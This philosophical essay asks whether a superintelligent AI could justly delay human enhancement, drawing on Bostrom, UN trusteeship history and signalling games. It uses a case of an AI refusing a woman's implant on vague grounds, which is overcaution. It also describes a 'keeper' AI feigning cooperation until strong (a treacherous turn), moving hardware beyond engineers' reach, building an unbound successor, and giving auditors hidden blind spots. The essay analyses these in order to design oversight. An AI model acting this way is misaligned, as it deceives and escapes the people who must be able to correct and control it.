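Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines physicists discovering in 1933 that they could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would eventually have failed, because science students could have rediscovered the method, and no government could have removed all the glass.

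According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless at least one of three present conditions changes: states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when the stakes are high, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

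Bostrom is writing about technology in general, but his argument applies to enhancement in two ways. More intelligent people would probably invent things faster, including dangerous things. Many more people could also build a weapon that only a few experts could build today, or an unsafe AI, which someone might build with good intentions.

Screening out dangerous applicants would help less than one might expect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would need to devastate civilization, and that every tenfold range between one and a million is equally likely. The chance that 8,000 attackers are enough is then

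log₁₀(8,000) / 6 ≈ 0.65

or 65 per cent. Stopping half of them lowers it only to 60 per cent. That reduces the risk by about 8 per cent, which is within the range of 5 to 10 per cent that Bostrom suggests.

The best reply is that the AI might be able to protect everyone. Bostrom argues that extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance would together make it safe to keep developing technology even if his hypothesis is true. A superintelligence that already ran human affairs could probably provide both. It could also control dangerous tools and leave people's minds alone. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine to make it. Someone who knows how to design a virus is much less dangerous if they cannot obtain the DNA. Similarly, training a powerful AI takes large data centres,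 which are far easier to detect than dangerous ideas.

This reply is most convincing while enhanced people are much less capable than the AI. As their abilities approached the AI's, they might find ways around its controls. The danger is therefore a better reason to slow the last steps of enhancement than to refuse the first ones.

Protection could also be oppressive. Bostrom describes a society in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, linked to software that detects suspicious behaviour. If this cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He admits that such a system could help despots survive and make people afraid to be unconventional. Replying to Bostrom, Cirkovic warns that expanding surveillance could radicalize people even if it were well intended. It might then create some of the attackers it was meant to stop.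 Monitoring laboratories and data centres would intrude on people's lives much less, so an AI should try that first.

### Intelligence without moral improvement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry that enhancing people with drugs or genetic engineering would speed up science and so give more power to a morally corrupt minority, as Fenton (2010) explains in *The perils of failing to enhance*. They conclude that people urgently need moral enhancement, meaning biological treatments that would make them more altruistic and just. Persson argues elsewhere that common-sense morality evolved in small societies with primitive technology but now has to guide people whose actions can affect the whole world for centuries.

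In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese discuss the philosopher John Harris's objection that waiting for moral enhancement could delay discoveries that save lives. They add that waiting could delay moral enhancement itself, since nobody yet knows how to make people good with a drug, and finding out would take a great deal of science.

Another objection is that intelligence and morality are hard to separate. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* argues that helping someone think well partly involves giving her certain moral goods. Honesty about evidence might be one of them. This is somewhat reassuring about most people, but a person can reason carefully and still be cruel, and Persson and Savulescu worry mainly about a small number of such people.

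It is also unclear who should run a programme of moral enhancement. *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) points out that if people are morally deficient, the policies they design will be too. A superintelligence with good values could avoid this problem, but the people under its rule could not simply assume that its values were good. An AI that adjusted people's characters before letting them grow could also make them more willing to accept its rule.

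Moral enhancement would probably be a poor security measure, because making the average person kinder would achieve little if several thousand people still wanted to destroy civilization. An AI that waited for all of them to change might wait forever. Persson and Savulescu's argument is more convincing as a reason to build safeguards and teach ethics alongside cognitive enhancement than as a reason to postpone it.

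### Dominance, copies and lost values

An AI might also fear that the first people it enhanced would dominate everyone else. Postponing the whole programme would not solve this, because somebody would be first whenever it began. The gap between one person's start and the next matters more than the date of the first. Suppose two people double their ability every five years and one starts a year before the other. The first stays 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, times as able as the second. With a ten-year gap, the first would be four times as able. An AI worried about dominance should therefore choose the first recipients by lottery and let others follow quickly.

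Moving quickly conflicts with testing, since the AI would want to watch the first volunteers for a while before treating anyone else. It could resolve this by pausing the volunteers' growth until the others caught up. They would keep what they had already gained, so this seems a reasonable condition for going first.

Emulation creates dangers of its own. If an emulated person and all her copies each made one copy a day and had enough hardware, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 days. They could outvote everyone else in an election that gave each copy a vote. Someone could also steal the file that contains a person's mind and run it without her consent.

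These dangers are not a reason to refuse teaching or implants. Governments could limit the number of copies by controlling hardware, and could give a person and all her copies a single vote. To prevent the abuse of surveillance, Bostrom suggests a system that works only if several independent parties give permission. The same arrangement could protect stored minds, because no single guard could start a copy. Theft would still be possible, but that risk falls mainly on the person in the file, so her willingness to take it should count for a lot. Her consent does not justify exposing her neighbours to the risk of being outvoted by her copies.

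Enhancement could also change a person's values so that she no longer wanted the old ones back. Reversible devices and evidence from earlier volunteers would reduce this risk, but waiting for them can also do irreversible harm. In a note to his paper, Bostrom describes a "bleeding world", which steadily loses value because, for example, people die before technology can give them much better lives. A ten-year delay might do little harm to a woman of thirty, but a woman of eighty might die before she could be enhanced. Uncertainty about her future values could justify a short delay for the younger woman, but the older one might reasonably prefer to take the risk.

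### Peoples who were "not yet able to stand"

Powerful states have claimed before that whole peoples needed more time under their guardianship. After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* placed many of these territories, known as mandates, under "advanced nations" that would govern on the League's behalf. The stated reason was that the inhabitants were "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. The article called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization".

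The Covenant offered an end to this tutelage only to certain communities of the former Turkish Empire, which would receive advice and assistance until they could stand alone. For Central Africa, it banned abuses such as the slave trade but did not mention eventual independence. It allowed the ruling powers to treat South West Africa and some Pacific islands as part of their own territory. South Africa kept South West Africa until the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990.

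Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant contained no test of whether a people could stand alone. Each ruling power had to send the League an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. But the article did not provide for petitions from the inhabitants or visits by the commission.

In 1945, the founders of the United Nations replaced the mandates with a trusteeship system, which *Chapter XII* of the UN Charter describes. One of its basic aims, under Article 76, was to help the inhabitants of every trust territory develop towards "self-government or independence", taking account of their circumstances and freely expressed wishes. Under *Chapter XIII*, a Trusteeship Council could accept petitions and arrange visits to the territories. It also wrote a questionnaire about political, economic, social and educational progress, which the administering countries had to answer every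 year.

Petitions and visits could at least bring a crisis to outsiders' attention. In December 1959, after violence in Belgian-administered Ruanda-Urundi, petitioners put their case to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly asked the Trusteeship Council to send its next East African mission early in 1960 to report on the causes of the violence.

But the administering countries had a lot of control over their own inspection. The Council had to agree on visit times with them. They also held half its seats, and since decisions needed a majority, they could block any criticism by voting together. Territories designated as strategic came under the Security Council. The United States administered the Pacific Islands on these terms and had a veto in the Security Council.

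### Somalia's deadline

Unlike most trust territories, Somalia had a set date for independence. In its 1949 resolution on the *Question of the disposal of the former Italian colonies*, the UN General Assembly recommended that Italian Somaliland become independent ten years after the approval of a trusteeship agreement. Italy, the former colonial power, would administer it until then. The American ambassador Philip Jessup argued that a largely pastoral people could hardly be expected to know how best to achieve self-government.

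An earlier draft would have let the General Assembly decide otherwise at the end of the ten years, but delegates removed that clause. Somalia would therefore become independent even if Italy thought it unready. Ten years was still long compared with the deadline of just over two years that the same resolution set for Libya. India had proposed regular reviews and a five-year limit for any former Italian colony under trusteeship.

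Somalia also had an advisory council based in Mogadishu, with representatives from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines. Country Studies explains that the council observed the Italian administration and reported on its progress. Urbano describes a planned series of economic, political and social programmes, a gradual transfer of the state to Somalis, and elections in 1956 and 1959. There were still doubts about money, and Cohen, in *Economic and Social problems of Somaliland under Italian Administration*, reported a World Bank mission's view that the finances after 1960 would depend on government spending and banana exports. The General Assembly recorded in *Date of the independence of the Trust Territory of Somaliland* (1959) that the Somali legislature had asked for independence sooner and that Italy supported the request. Despite the financial doubts, Somalia became independent on 1 July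 1960, five months early.

The deadline did not ensure that everything was ready. British Somaliland, which joined the new state, had been outside the trusteeship and had stagnated. Country Studies says that the difference between the two territories made them hard to unite. In 1969 a coup overthrew Somalia's elected government, and nobody knows whether another ten years of Italian rule would have prevented it.

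The United Nations had eleven trust territories, seven in Africa and four in Oceania, according to Wikipedia's *United Nations Trusteeship Council*. The United Nations' *International Trusteeship System* reports that all of them became independent or voluntarily joined neighbouring countries. The last was Palau, part of the Pacific Islands territory. Its people voted in 1993 for free association with the United States, and it became independent in 1994, nearly half a century after the UN Charter. The Council suspended its work that November.

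| | League mandates | UN trusteeships in general | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised outcome | Standing alone, for some former Turkish communities only | Self-government or independence | Independence |
| Deadline | None | None in the Charter | Ten years |
| Inspection | Annual reports | Annual reports and agreed visits | The same, plus a resident advisory council |
| Petitions | Not in Article 22 | Yes | Yes |

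### Why unpreparedness stopped being an excuse

In Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly (1960) declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It recognized self-determination as a right of all peoples, so they did not have to earn it. It also stated that colonialism held back the social, cultural and economic development of dependent peoples. If so, colonial rule might have prevented the preparation that a people was expected to complete before independence. Kant had made a similar point about guardians who never let anyone practise walking. The countries that judged whether a people was ready also had a conflict of interest, because they could lose territory if they said yes.

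The United Nations' account of the debate, *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, records that 43 African and Asian countries sponsored the resolution, which the Assembly adopted by 89 votes to none, with 9 abstentions. Britain, Australia and New Zealand had argued that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase and that each territory's circumstances were different. Their argument had some basis. Britain pointed out that 14 of its territories had fewer than 100,000 people, who had to think carefully about what form of independence would suit them.

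The Assembly called for immediate steps to transfer power, but rejected a Soviet proposal to make every colony independent by the end of 1961. It therefore left some room for practical arrangements but did not accept unpreparedness as a reason to put off the decision.

### What the comparison leaves out

The peoples under mandates and trusteeships were as able as their administrators. They lacked schools, money and experience of running a modern state, often because colonial rulers had kept these from them. Colonial powers exaggerated their wards' incapacity, but that does not show that a superintelligence would do the same, because it might be right that humans could not do its work.

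Independence also required much less than enhancement would. Somalis needed to be able to govern only themselves, not Italy, and Italy could give them that power by leaving. An AI cannot promise that a brain treatment will be safe by a certain date, because the research may fail. The comparison is therefore stronger when people ask to run their own affairs than when they ask for enhancement.

The conflict of interest remains even if the difference in ability is real. Whoever benefits from a delay should not be the only judge of whether it is necessary. A benevolent AI might gain nothing from keeping people dependent, but they could not safely take its word for that.

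### Checks on a delay

The trusteeship system worked best where outsiders could see what the administrator was doing and where the wards knew when its rule would end. An AI that wanted to delay someone's enhancement should have to meet similar requirements:

1. It gives a reason that identifies the harm, the people at risk and the enhancement that would cause it.
2. It names a condition for ending the delay that people or the AI can actually meet, and that someone else can verify.
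3. It sets a date for review. Unless it can show on that date that the condition is still unmet, it has to allow at least the next small step.
4. Outside inspectors examine the evidence at times of their own choosing.
5. The person can complain to a body that the AI does not control and that has the power to overturn the decision.

Unlike Somalia's deadline, the review date does not end the delay automatically and completely, because one missed deadline could then release something that killed millions of people. Allowing only the next step limits the damage but still prevents the AI from prolonging the delay by doing nothing.

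Explaining a refusal can be dangerous. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons, the physicist who discovers the method has to persuade his colleagues not to publish related work. They may ignore him unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. An AI that had found an equally simple weapon could not tell the public about it. It could tell a few inspectors in confidence and publicly admit that it was keeping part of its reason secret. The inspectors would need the power to reject the secret reason, because otherwise the AI could use secrecy to justify any refusal.

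Inspecting a superintelligence would be much harder than inspecting Italy. The inspectors might not understand its forecasts. They could get help from AI systems built by other people, though these might have the same faults, and they could insist on conditions that humans can test themselves. The inspectors also could not force the superintelligence to accept their decision, so its designers would have to build it to accept such decisions before it became powerful enough to ignore them.

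### Rosa's request

Suppose Rosa, a 58-year-old water engineer, lives in a valley that an AI plans to flood in twelve years to supply several cities with water. She wants to check the plan but cannot keep track of how its parts affect one another, so she asks for an implant that would enlarge her working memory. The AI refuses, saying humans are not ready for such powerful minds.

This refusal fails every check except the right to complain. It identifies no particular harm, has no review date, and would leave inspectors with nothing to examine. Rosa could never prove that humanity was ready. She can still complain to an independent panel, which demands a better explanation.

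The AI then says that volunteers with the implant learned biology so quickly that a few could probably have designed a dangerous virus, and that some laboratories in the region still make DNA without checking what customers order. The danger is specific, and the panel's inspectors confirm both facts. The AI proposes to install screening in every laboratory within two years. The inspectors will then send 300 disguised orders for dangerous DNA, and Rosa can have the implant if the laboratories block them all. If 1 in 100 such orders could still get through, the chance of blocking all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so passing would be good evidence that the screening worked.

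Rosa objects that she has no interest in viruses. The panel accepts this but upholds the delay, because the AI cannot give the implant to every harmless applicant without also giving it to some dangerous ones. Her other complaint, that nothing about the laboratories prevents the AI from teaching her, is more successful. The panel tells the AI to start explaining the plan to her immediately, in parts she can follow, and not to begin any irreversible work in the valley before the review.

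After two years, if the laboratories blocked every order, Rosa would get her implant. If six orders got through even though the AI had installed the screening on time, another year's delay would be reasonable while it fixed the faults. But if the AI had never installed the screening, it would be justifying the delay with a danger it had chosen not to remove. The implant might still be too risky to give out, so the panel should have human engineers install the screening and set a new date that does not depend on the AI's cooperation.

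## What an offer of enhancement proves about the AI that makes it

Suppose the laboratories pass the inspectors' test and the AI gives Rosa her implant on time. A steward would do that, but a keeper with purposes of its own might too, if it wanted better engineers or fewer complaints. How much Rosa can conclude about the AI from the implant depends on how likely each kind of AI would be to offer it.

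### Offers and silence in numbers

Suppose the AI is equally likely to be a steward or a keeper, and that a steward would offer enhancement 80 times in 100. If the AI makes the offer, the chance that it is a steward is

0.8 / (0.8 + k)

where k is the probability that a keeper would make the same offer. If k is 0.4, the chance rises from 50 per cent to only 67 per cent. If k is 0.05, it rises to 94 per cent.

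If the AI never makes an offer, the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1 − k), which gives 25 per cent in the first case and 17 per cent in the second. A good reason for delay weakens this inference. Suppose inspectors confirm a danger that would make either kind of AI half as likely to offer enhancement for now:

| What people observe | Keeper normally offers 40% of the time | Keeper normally offers 5% of the time |
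|---|---|---|
| An offer | 67% | 94% |
| No offer, and no reason for delay | 25% | 17% |
| No offer, and a confirmed reason for delay | 43% | 38% |

When the danger is confirmed, an AI's failure to offer enhancement is only mild evidence against it. The results also depend on the starting odds. If people thought that only one powerful AI in ten would be a steward, an offer would raise the chance to 18 per cent when k is 0.4, and to 64 per cent when k is 0.05. Repeated offers may add little evidence. If three offers were independent, and each was twice as likely from a steward as from a keeper, they would raise a 50 per cent chance of a steward to 89 per cent. But a keeper that had decided to pretend would make all three, so Rosa would learn almost nothing from the second and third.

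People can also read too much into silence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI trying to protect a defender can publicly reveal whether the defender is strong or weak. Once the AI can speak, an attacker takes its silence to mean weakness and launches a major attack. The AI must therefore reveal strength whenever it sees it, and on average the defender does worse than with no AI. The AI could avoid this by committing beforehand to say nothing informative. Similarly, if an AI's designers announced that it would make no offers for its first ten years, nobody could hold its silence during those years against it.

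### Why an expensive offer may prove nothing

Economists and political scientists study this kind of inference with signalling games. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the standard version, in which a sender knows its own type and chooses a message, and a receiver who sees the message but not the type then decides what to do.

The best-known example comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). Some applicants will produce 1 unit of output and others 2, but employers cannot tell which is which before hiring. Getting y units of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort as well as money. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who got 1.5 units would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 he would get with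 no education, so he goes without. A more productive applicant would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets the education. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

Employers can learn about applicants from their education only because it is harder for some than for others. If it were equally hard for everyone, all the applicants would make the same choice. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to burden a dishonest sender but need not burden an honest one. A steward's offer to help Rosa grow could therefore be good evidence even if the steward were delighted to make it, as long as a keeper would hate to.

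The employers in Spence's model hire repeatedly and later learn how productive each worker is, so they can correct their mistakes. But humanity might get only one superintelligence, and might not learn whether it is benevolent until it is too late to replace it.

Spence also distinguishes signals from indices, which are visible characteristics that an applicant cannot change, such as age. An AI that can rewrite its own code may have very few indices. The record of how its designers trained it could be one, provided people keep the record where the AI cannot alter it.

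### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) described two ways for national leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by spending money now, whatever happens later, as when they mobilize troops. They can also tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, though he acknowledged that this does not seem to hold in every real case.

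CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), but with governments and companies as the senders. For instance, a company might tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models. Patell and Guest come closer to Rosa's problem in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), where they ask how the United States, if it were about to gain overwhelming power through AI, could convince its rivals that it would not use that power to destroy them. An AI about to gain power over everyone would be in a similar position.

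Their model shows why sinking costs may fail to reassure people. Suppose people will try to stop the AI unless it reassures them, and that it would lose 10 units of whatever it values in a fight. Dominating people would be worth another 100 units to a keeper, but nothing to a harmless AI that only wants to avoid a fight. The harmless AI would therefore give up as much as 10 units to reassure people, and the keeper as much as 110. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the keeper would deter the harmless AI first, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires.

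But this result assumes that the harmless AI has nothing to gain from being in power. A steward might strongly want people to trust it, because it could then cure diseases and teach them. If that were worth 200 to it, it would give up as much as 210, and an offer that required giving up 150 would distinguish it from the keeper. So sunk costs can distinguish the two, but only if the steward cares more about helping people than the keeper cares about using them.

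The result changes if the AI is bound to its promise. Suppose independent engineers can shut down much of its hardware if it stops helping people grow, and that it would lose 120 if they did. A keeper that broke its promise would end up with 100 − 120, or −20, so it would keep the promise, as would a steward. Rosa could not tell which one she was dealing with, but she would get the help either way, which may matter more to her than the AI's motives.

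It is hard to make the penalty last. Patell and Guest point out that a country with overwhelming power might no longer care what other countries could do to it. An AI might likewise move its hardware out of the engineers' reach, or build a successor that had made no such promise.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds reducible costs, which the sender incurs at once and can recover later through its own actions. An AI could hand half its computers to a human trustee and get them back in stages as people became more capable. In Quek's experiments, every kind of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. But credibility is only what an audience believes, and a superintelligence might be very good at seeming credible.

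### Whether uplift costs a keeper more

The most obvious burden of uplift is the resources it would require. At an estimated 4,500 to 9,000 advanced chips per person, emulating 8 billion people would take 36 trillion to 72 trillion chips, a noticeable demand on the resources of an AI confined to Earth. But a steward would need as many chips as a keeper, so we can't tell them apart by this burden alone.

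Giving people power is a more promising signal. Once Rosa understands the plan for her valley, she can organize her neighbours against it. Their opposition might force a steward to change the plan, but it might make a keeper lose control of the valley.

Enhanced people would also be better at detecting deception. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a particular fraud in a given year. If 500 of them look for it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. This scrutiny could ruin a keeper but would do little harm to a steward with nothing to hide.

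*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) considers an adviser that is either friendly or wants the opposite of what the person wants. The hostile adviser will not give advice that would win the person a great prize, even to earn trust, because it wants to prevent that outcome. But if it can use that trust to trick the person into something worse in the next round, it will copy whatever the friendly adviser does. By this reasoning, an offer of growth identifies a steward only if the growth would defeat a keeper's purposes.

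An AI far enough ahead could enhance humans without giving up its lead. If it were a thousand times as able as people, it could make all of them ten times as able and still be a hundred times as able as they were.

A keeper could also choose which abilities to improve. Yoder observes that states with hostile aims have an incentive to blame their bad behaviour on issues the other side cares little about. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany told the Allies that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Similarly, a keeper could make people brilliant at music and mathematics but never at auditing AI systems, and blame the omission on some minor medical difficulty.

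Worse, the AI would be altering the minds of the people who were supposed to catch it. If it gave all 500 investigators the same blind spot, together they would be no more likely to discover the fraud than one of them alone, and perhaps none of them could. They might sincerely testify that the AI had hidden nothing.

Enhancing humans is a risk to an AI that wants to keep control of them only when it gives them abilities that threaten that control and the AI has not shaped them to suit itself. School lessons from an AI with an enormous lead are therefore almost no evidence of its motives. An offer to enhance independent auditors, using a procedure that someone else controls, is much better evidence.

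### Promises from an AI that is still weak

An AI that does not yet have power has a strong reason to promise to help humans grow, whatever its aims are. Bostrom called the danger a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough (quoted in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, 2023). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that revealing hostile goals while people could still modify the AI or shut it down would make those goals harder to achieve.

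States face the same problem. Yoder notes that China showed no significant wish to overturn the international order in the early 2000s. American observers could not conclude much from this, because even a hostile China would have cooperated to avoid opposition while its economy grew.

If a weak keeper promised growth as often as a steward, 80 times in 100, the promise would leave the chance of stewardship at 50 per cent. A keeper that already ruled securely would have much less reason to pretend. If it offered enhancement only 5 times in 100, while a steward still did so 80 times, an offer would raise the chance of stewardship to 94 per cent. People would therefore learn more from the AI's conduct after it took power, but by then they could do little with what they learned.

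Yoder mentions a partial remedy, in which a declining state withdraws from one region to see what the rising state does there. People could similarly let an AI run one town without interference. But the AI would probably know that they were watching, and even a keeper would run the town well if it were patient.

Publishing the uplift test could make the problem worse. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is about signals from AI developers, raises the question of how perverse incentives might change a signal's meaning. If designers approved only AIs that offered to help people grow, they could end up training keepers to make the offer. In the calculation, k would then rise towards 0.8, and an offer would stop being evidence.

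Even a sincere AI might change. Patell and Guest model this with a restrained state that becomes aggressive with probability p before it gains overwhelming power. Its rivals should refrain from a preventive attack only if p is no greater than the loss from fighting divided by the loss from being conquered. If people would lose 10 units by stopping an AI now and 200 by living under a keeper, they should let it take power only if the chance of such a change is 5 per cent or less, however convinced they are of its present goodwill. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, also argues that sudden growth in AI capabilities would make credible bargains between humans and AIs difficult. His proposals include measuring those capabilities better and capping their improvement, which would give people more time to notice a change.

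### What would make an offer informative

An offer is better evidence when it includes conditions that a keeper would find hard to accept. Each row below adds one condition to those above it. The probabilities are invented, but they show how the inference could change:

| The offer | Steward makes it | Keeper makes it | Chance that the AI is a steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement, with no conditions | 80% | 40% | 67% |
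| The AI cannot easily take it back | 78% | 30% | 72% |
| Humans can inspect the methods | 75% | 18% | 81% |
| The AI's critics can take part | 72% | 10% | 88% |
| It begins while humans can still refuse the AI power | 65% | 3% | 96% |

The first condition restricts only the AI. Rosa should still be able to have her implant removed, but the AI should not be able to switch it off when she votes against the reservoir. Teaching meets this condition easily, since it is hard to make someone forget hydraulics. An emulation running on the AI's own computers fails it completely. A keeper gives up much less when it can cancel the gift.

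Inspecting implants makes it harder for an AI to shape minds secretly. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) warns that an AI's hard-to-fake signals can be diluted by easily faked ones, such as an appearance of competence, and recommends that users require disclosures they can verify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a misaligned system might give false information or conceal what it has done, so its own description of an implant would be weak evidence. Human surgeons would need to build some of the implants themselves and test them on people the AI had never met.

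But inspectors cannot easily prove that something is absent. In Patell and Guest's case, a rival would have to know that the United States had no dangerous AI systems hidden in secret data centres. Rosa's inspectors would have the same trouble ruling out a hidden flaw in the implant or a secret second AI. That is why, in the table, a keeper still accepts inspection 18 times in 100.

Opening the programme to critics prevents the AI from enhancing only its admirers. If one applicant in five is a known critic and a fair lottery chooses 30 people, the chance of choosing no critics is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800, so someone should examine the lottery if that happens. A keeper might let in a few critics and hope to win them over, but that would be a considerable risk.

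The last condition requires the AI to begin the work early, while people can still say no, rather than only promise it. A promise made at that stage proves little, because an AI planning a treacherous turn could make the same one. Giving 200 independent critics better minds that early is dangerous for a keeper, because they might expose it before it is strong enough to resist. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that only 3 keepers in 100 would try.

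The steward's numbers also fall, because an honest AI may find these conditions hard to accept. Yoder argues that disarmament is a risky signal even for peaceful states, since it exposes them to attack by others. A steward could likewise worry that early methods would injure volunteers, or that one of the critics would use her new abilities to build a weapon. If the AI does not make the offer in the last row, the chance that it is a steward is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.97), or 27 per cent, so people should ask for its reasons before condemning it.

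An early start would also help even if people had misjudged the AI's motives. If the AI turned out to be a keeper, the 200 critics would still have their new abilities, and the humans who had built some of the implants could make more.

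## Whether permanent inequality with a benevolent ruler is acceptable

Suppose people somehow become certain that the AI is a steward, but no teaching, surgery or emulation ever makes them its equals. Rosa objects to the reservoir, the AI listens to her, and the valley stays dry. She has what she wanted, but only because the AI was willing to give way. Some philosophers think this dependence makes her unfree, while others think she has little to complain about.

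### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that people should not want to be an AI's pets, however kind it is. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which people are free only if nobody dominates them. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit explained that one agent dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

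1. The first agent is able to interfere with the second.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that are open to the second agent.

Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Even a wise and generous decision can therefore be arbitrary. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that someone can interfere with a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time. The employer still dominates her, because she speaks only with his permission.

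On the more familiar idea of negative liberty, the worker is free as long as nobody actually stops her. Sparrow suspects that this idea's popularity helps explain why writers on superintelligence worry so much about making it friendly and so little about its power. *Digital Domination* (2025), which makes a republican case about AI, also argues that being free takes more than being unimpeded.

A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice, so the dispute is about whether benevolence would stop its power from being arbitrary. Sparrow argues that even if it interfered only for people's good, it would still be a dictator, because they could not resist it. It might instead ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify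 its actions in terms that citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might explain itself better than any government, but people probably could not overthrow it.

Designers might also guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican intuitions, but says that people would remain unfree as long as the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a mind with such a limit would be a genuine agent. If the AI's motives could never change, any mistake in its idea of what is good for people would also be permanent.

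Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", in which citizens who do not dominate one another can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. People who lived at an AI's mercy would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs please the people who feed them. Sparrow treats people's feelings as a fairly reliable sign of whether someone dominates them. Pettit's 2026 version of the test depends only on whether they have good reason for fear or deference. That version suits a superintelligence better, because an AI might be very good at putting the people it dominates at ease.

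### Whether unused power matters

An example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt seems to count against Sparrow. In it, a man votes for a candidate, but someone nearby would have forced him to do so if he had been about to choose differently. The other person never acts, and Frankfurt concluded that the voter is fully responsible for his choice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) asks why an AI's unused power should then matter. Its republican answer is that it matters who is responsible for the power going unused. If people can stop the AI, its restraint is partly their achievement, but if they cannot, they depend on its choice.

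This answer may not persuade people who care only about what happens to them. A better reply is that responsibility and freedom are different. Someone who stays in a locked room because she likes it is responsible for staying, even though she is not free to leave.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that republicans worry about things that merely could happen. Pettit replies that it is easy to confuse the risk of a future tyrant with the power someone already has over people. People should worry about a future tyrant in proportion to how likely one is. But if someone can already interfere in their lives, they also have a complaint about the power itself, however unlikely he is to use it. On this view, people today face only a risk of domination by a superintelligence. Once one existed and knew what it could do to them, it would dominate them even if it never interfered.

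Kolodny thinks the real wrong is being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, which he says can happen only between individual, natural persons. Pettit does not apply this to AI, but it implies that a superintelligence that was not a natural person could not make anyone its inferior in Kolodny's sense. Its rule might therefore be less insulting than a king's. That seems plausible for a machine that runs the water supply in the background, but less so for one that argues with Rosa and always wins.

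Sparrow had discussed unused power before in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, a reply to Persson and Savulescu about a "God Machine". Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe it as a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from deciding to commit atrocities. They had argued that it takes no freedom from people who choose to act morally. Sparrow answered that the machine could use the same techniques to control any other motive, so it dominates even people whose decisions it never changes. In *Enharrisment* (2016), Persson and Savulescu accept that the God Machine undermines freedom. But they had also argued that preventing terrible crimes might justify the loss, so the remaining question is how much this kind of freedom is worth.

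### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, agrees that a friendly superintelligence would reduce people's freedom but doubts that this would be so bad. He sets out Sparrow's argument in three premises: people should want to be free; if they should, they should not want anything to dominate them; and if they should not want to be dominated, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, meaning a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good. If the argument works, people should also hope that there is no God, so anyone who hopes that God exists has to reject one of the premises.

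Luck looks for a difference between God and the AI in each of Sparrow's points and finds none:

- **Good intentions:** God would interfere only for good reasons, but Sparrow says that good reasons are not enough.
- **The power to overthrow:** God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove him if they disagreed.
- **Limits on desire:** Sparrow doubts that a mind unable to want harm is a real agent. A perfectly good God could not want harm either, and people usually think of God as an agent. Luck adds that a decent person cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun.
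- **The eyeball test:** nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

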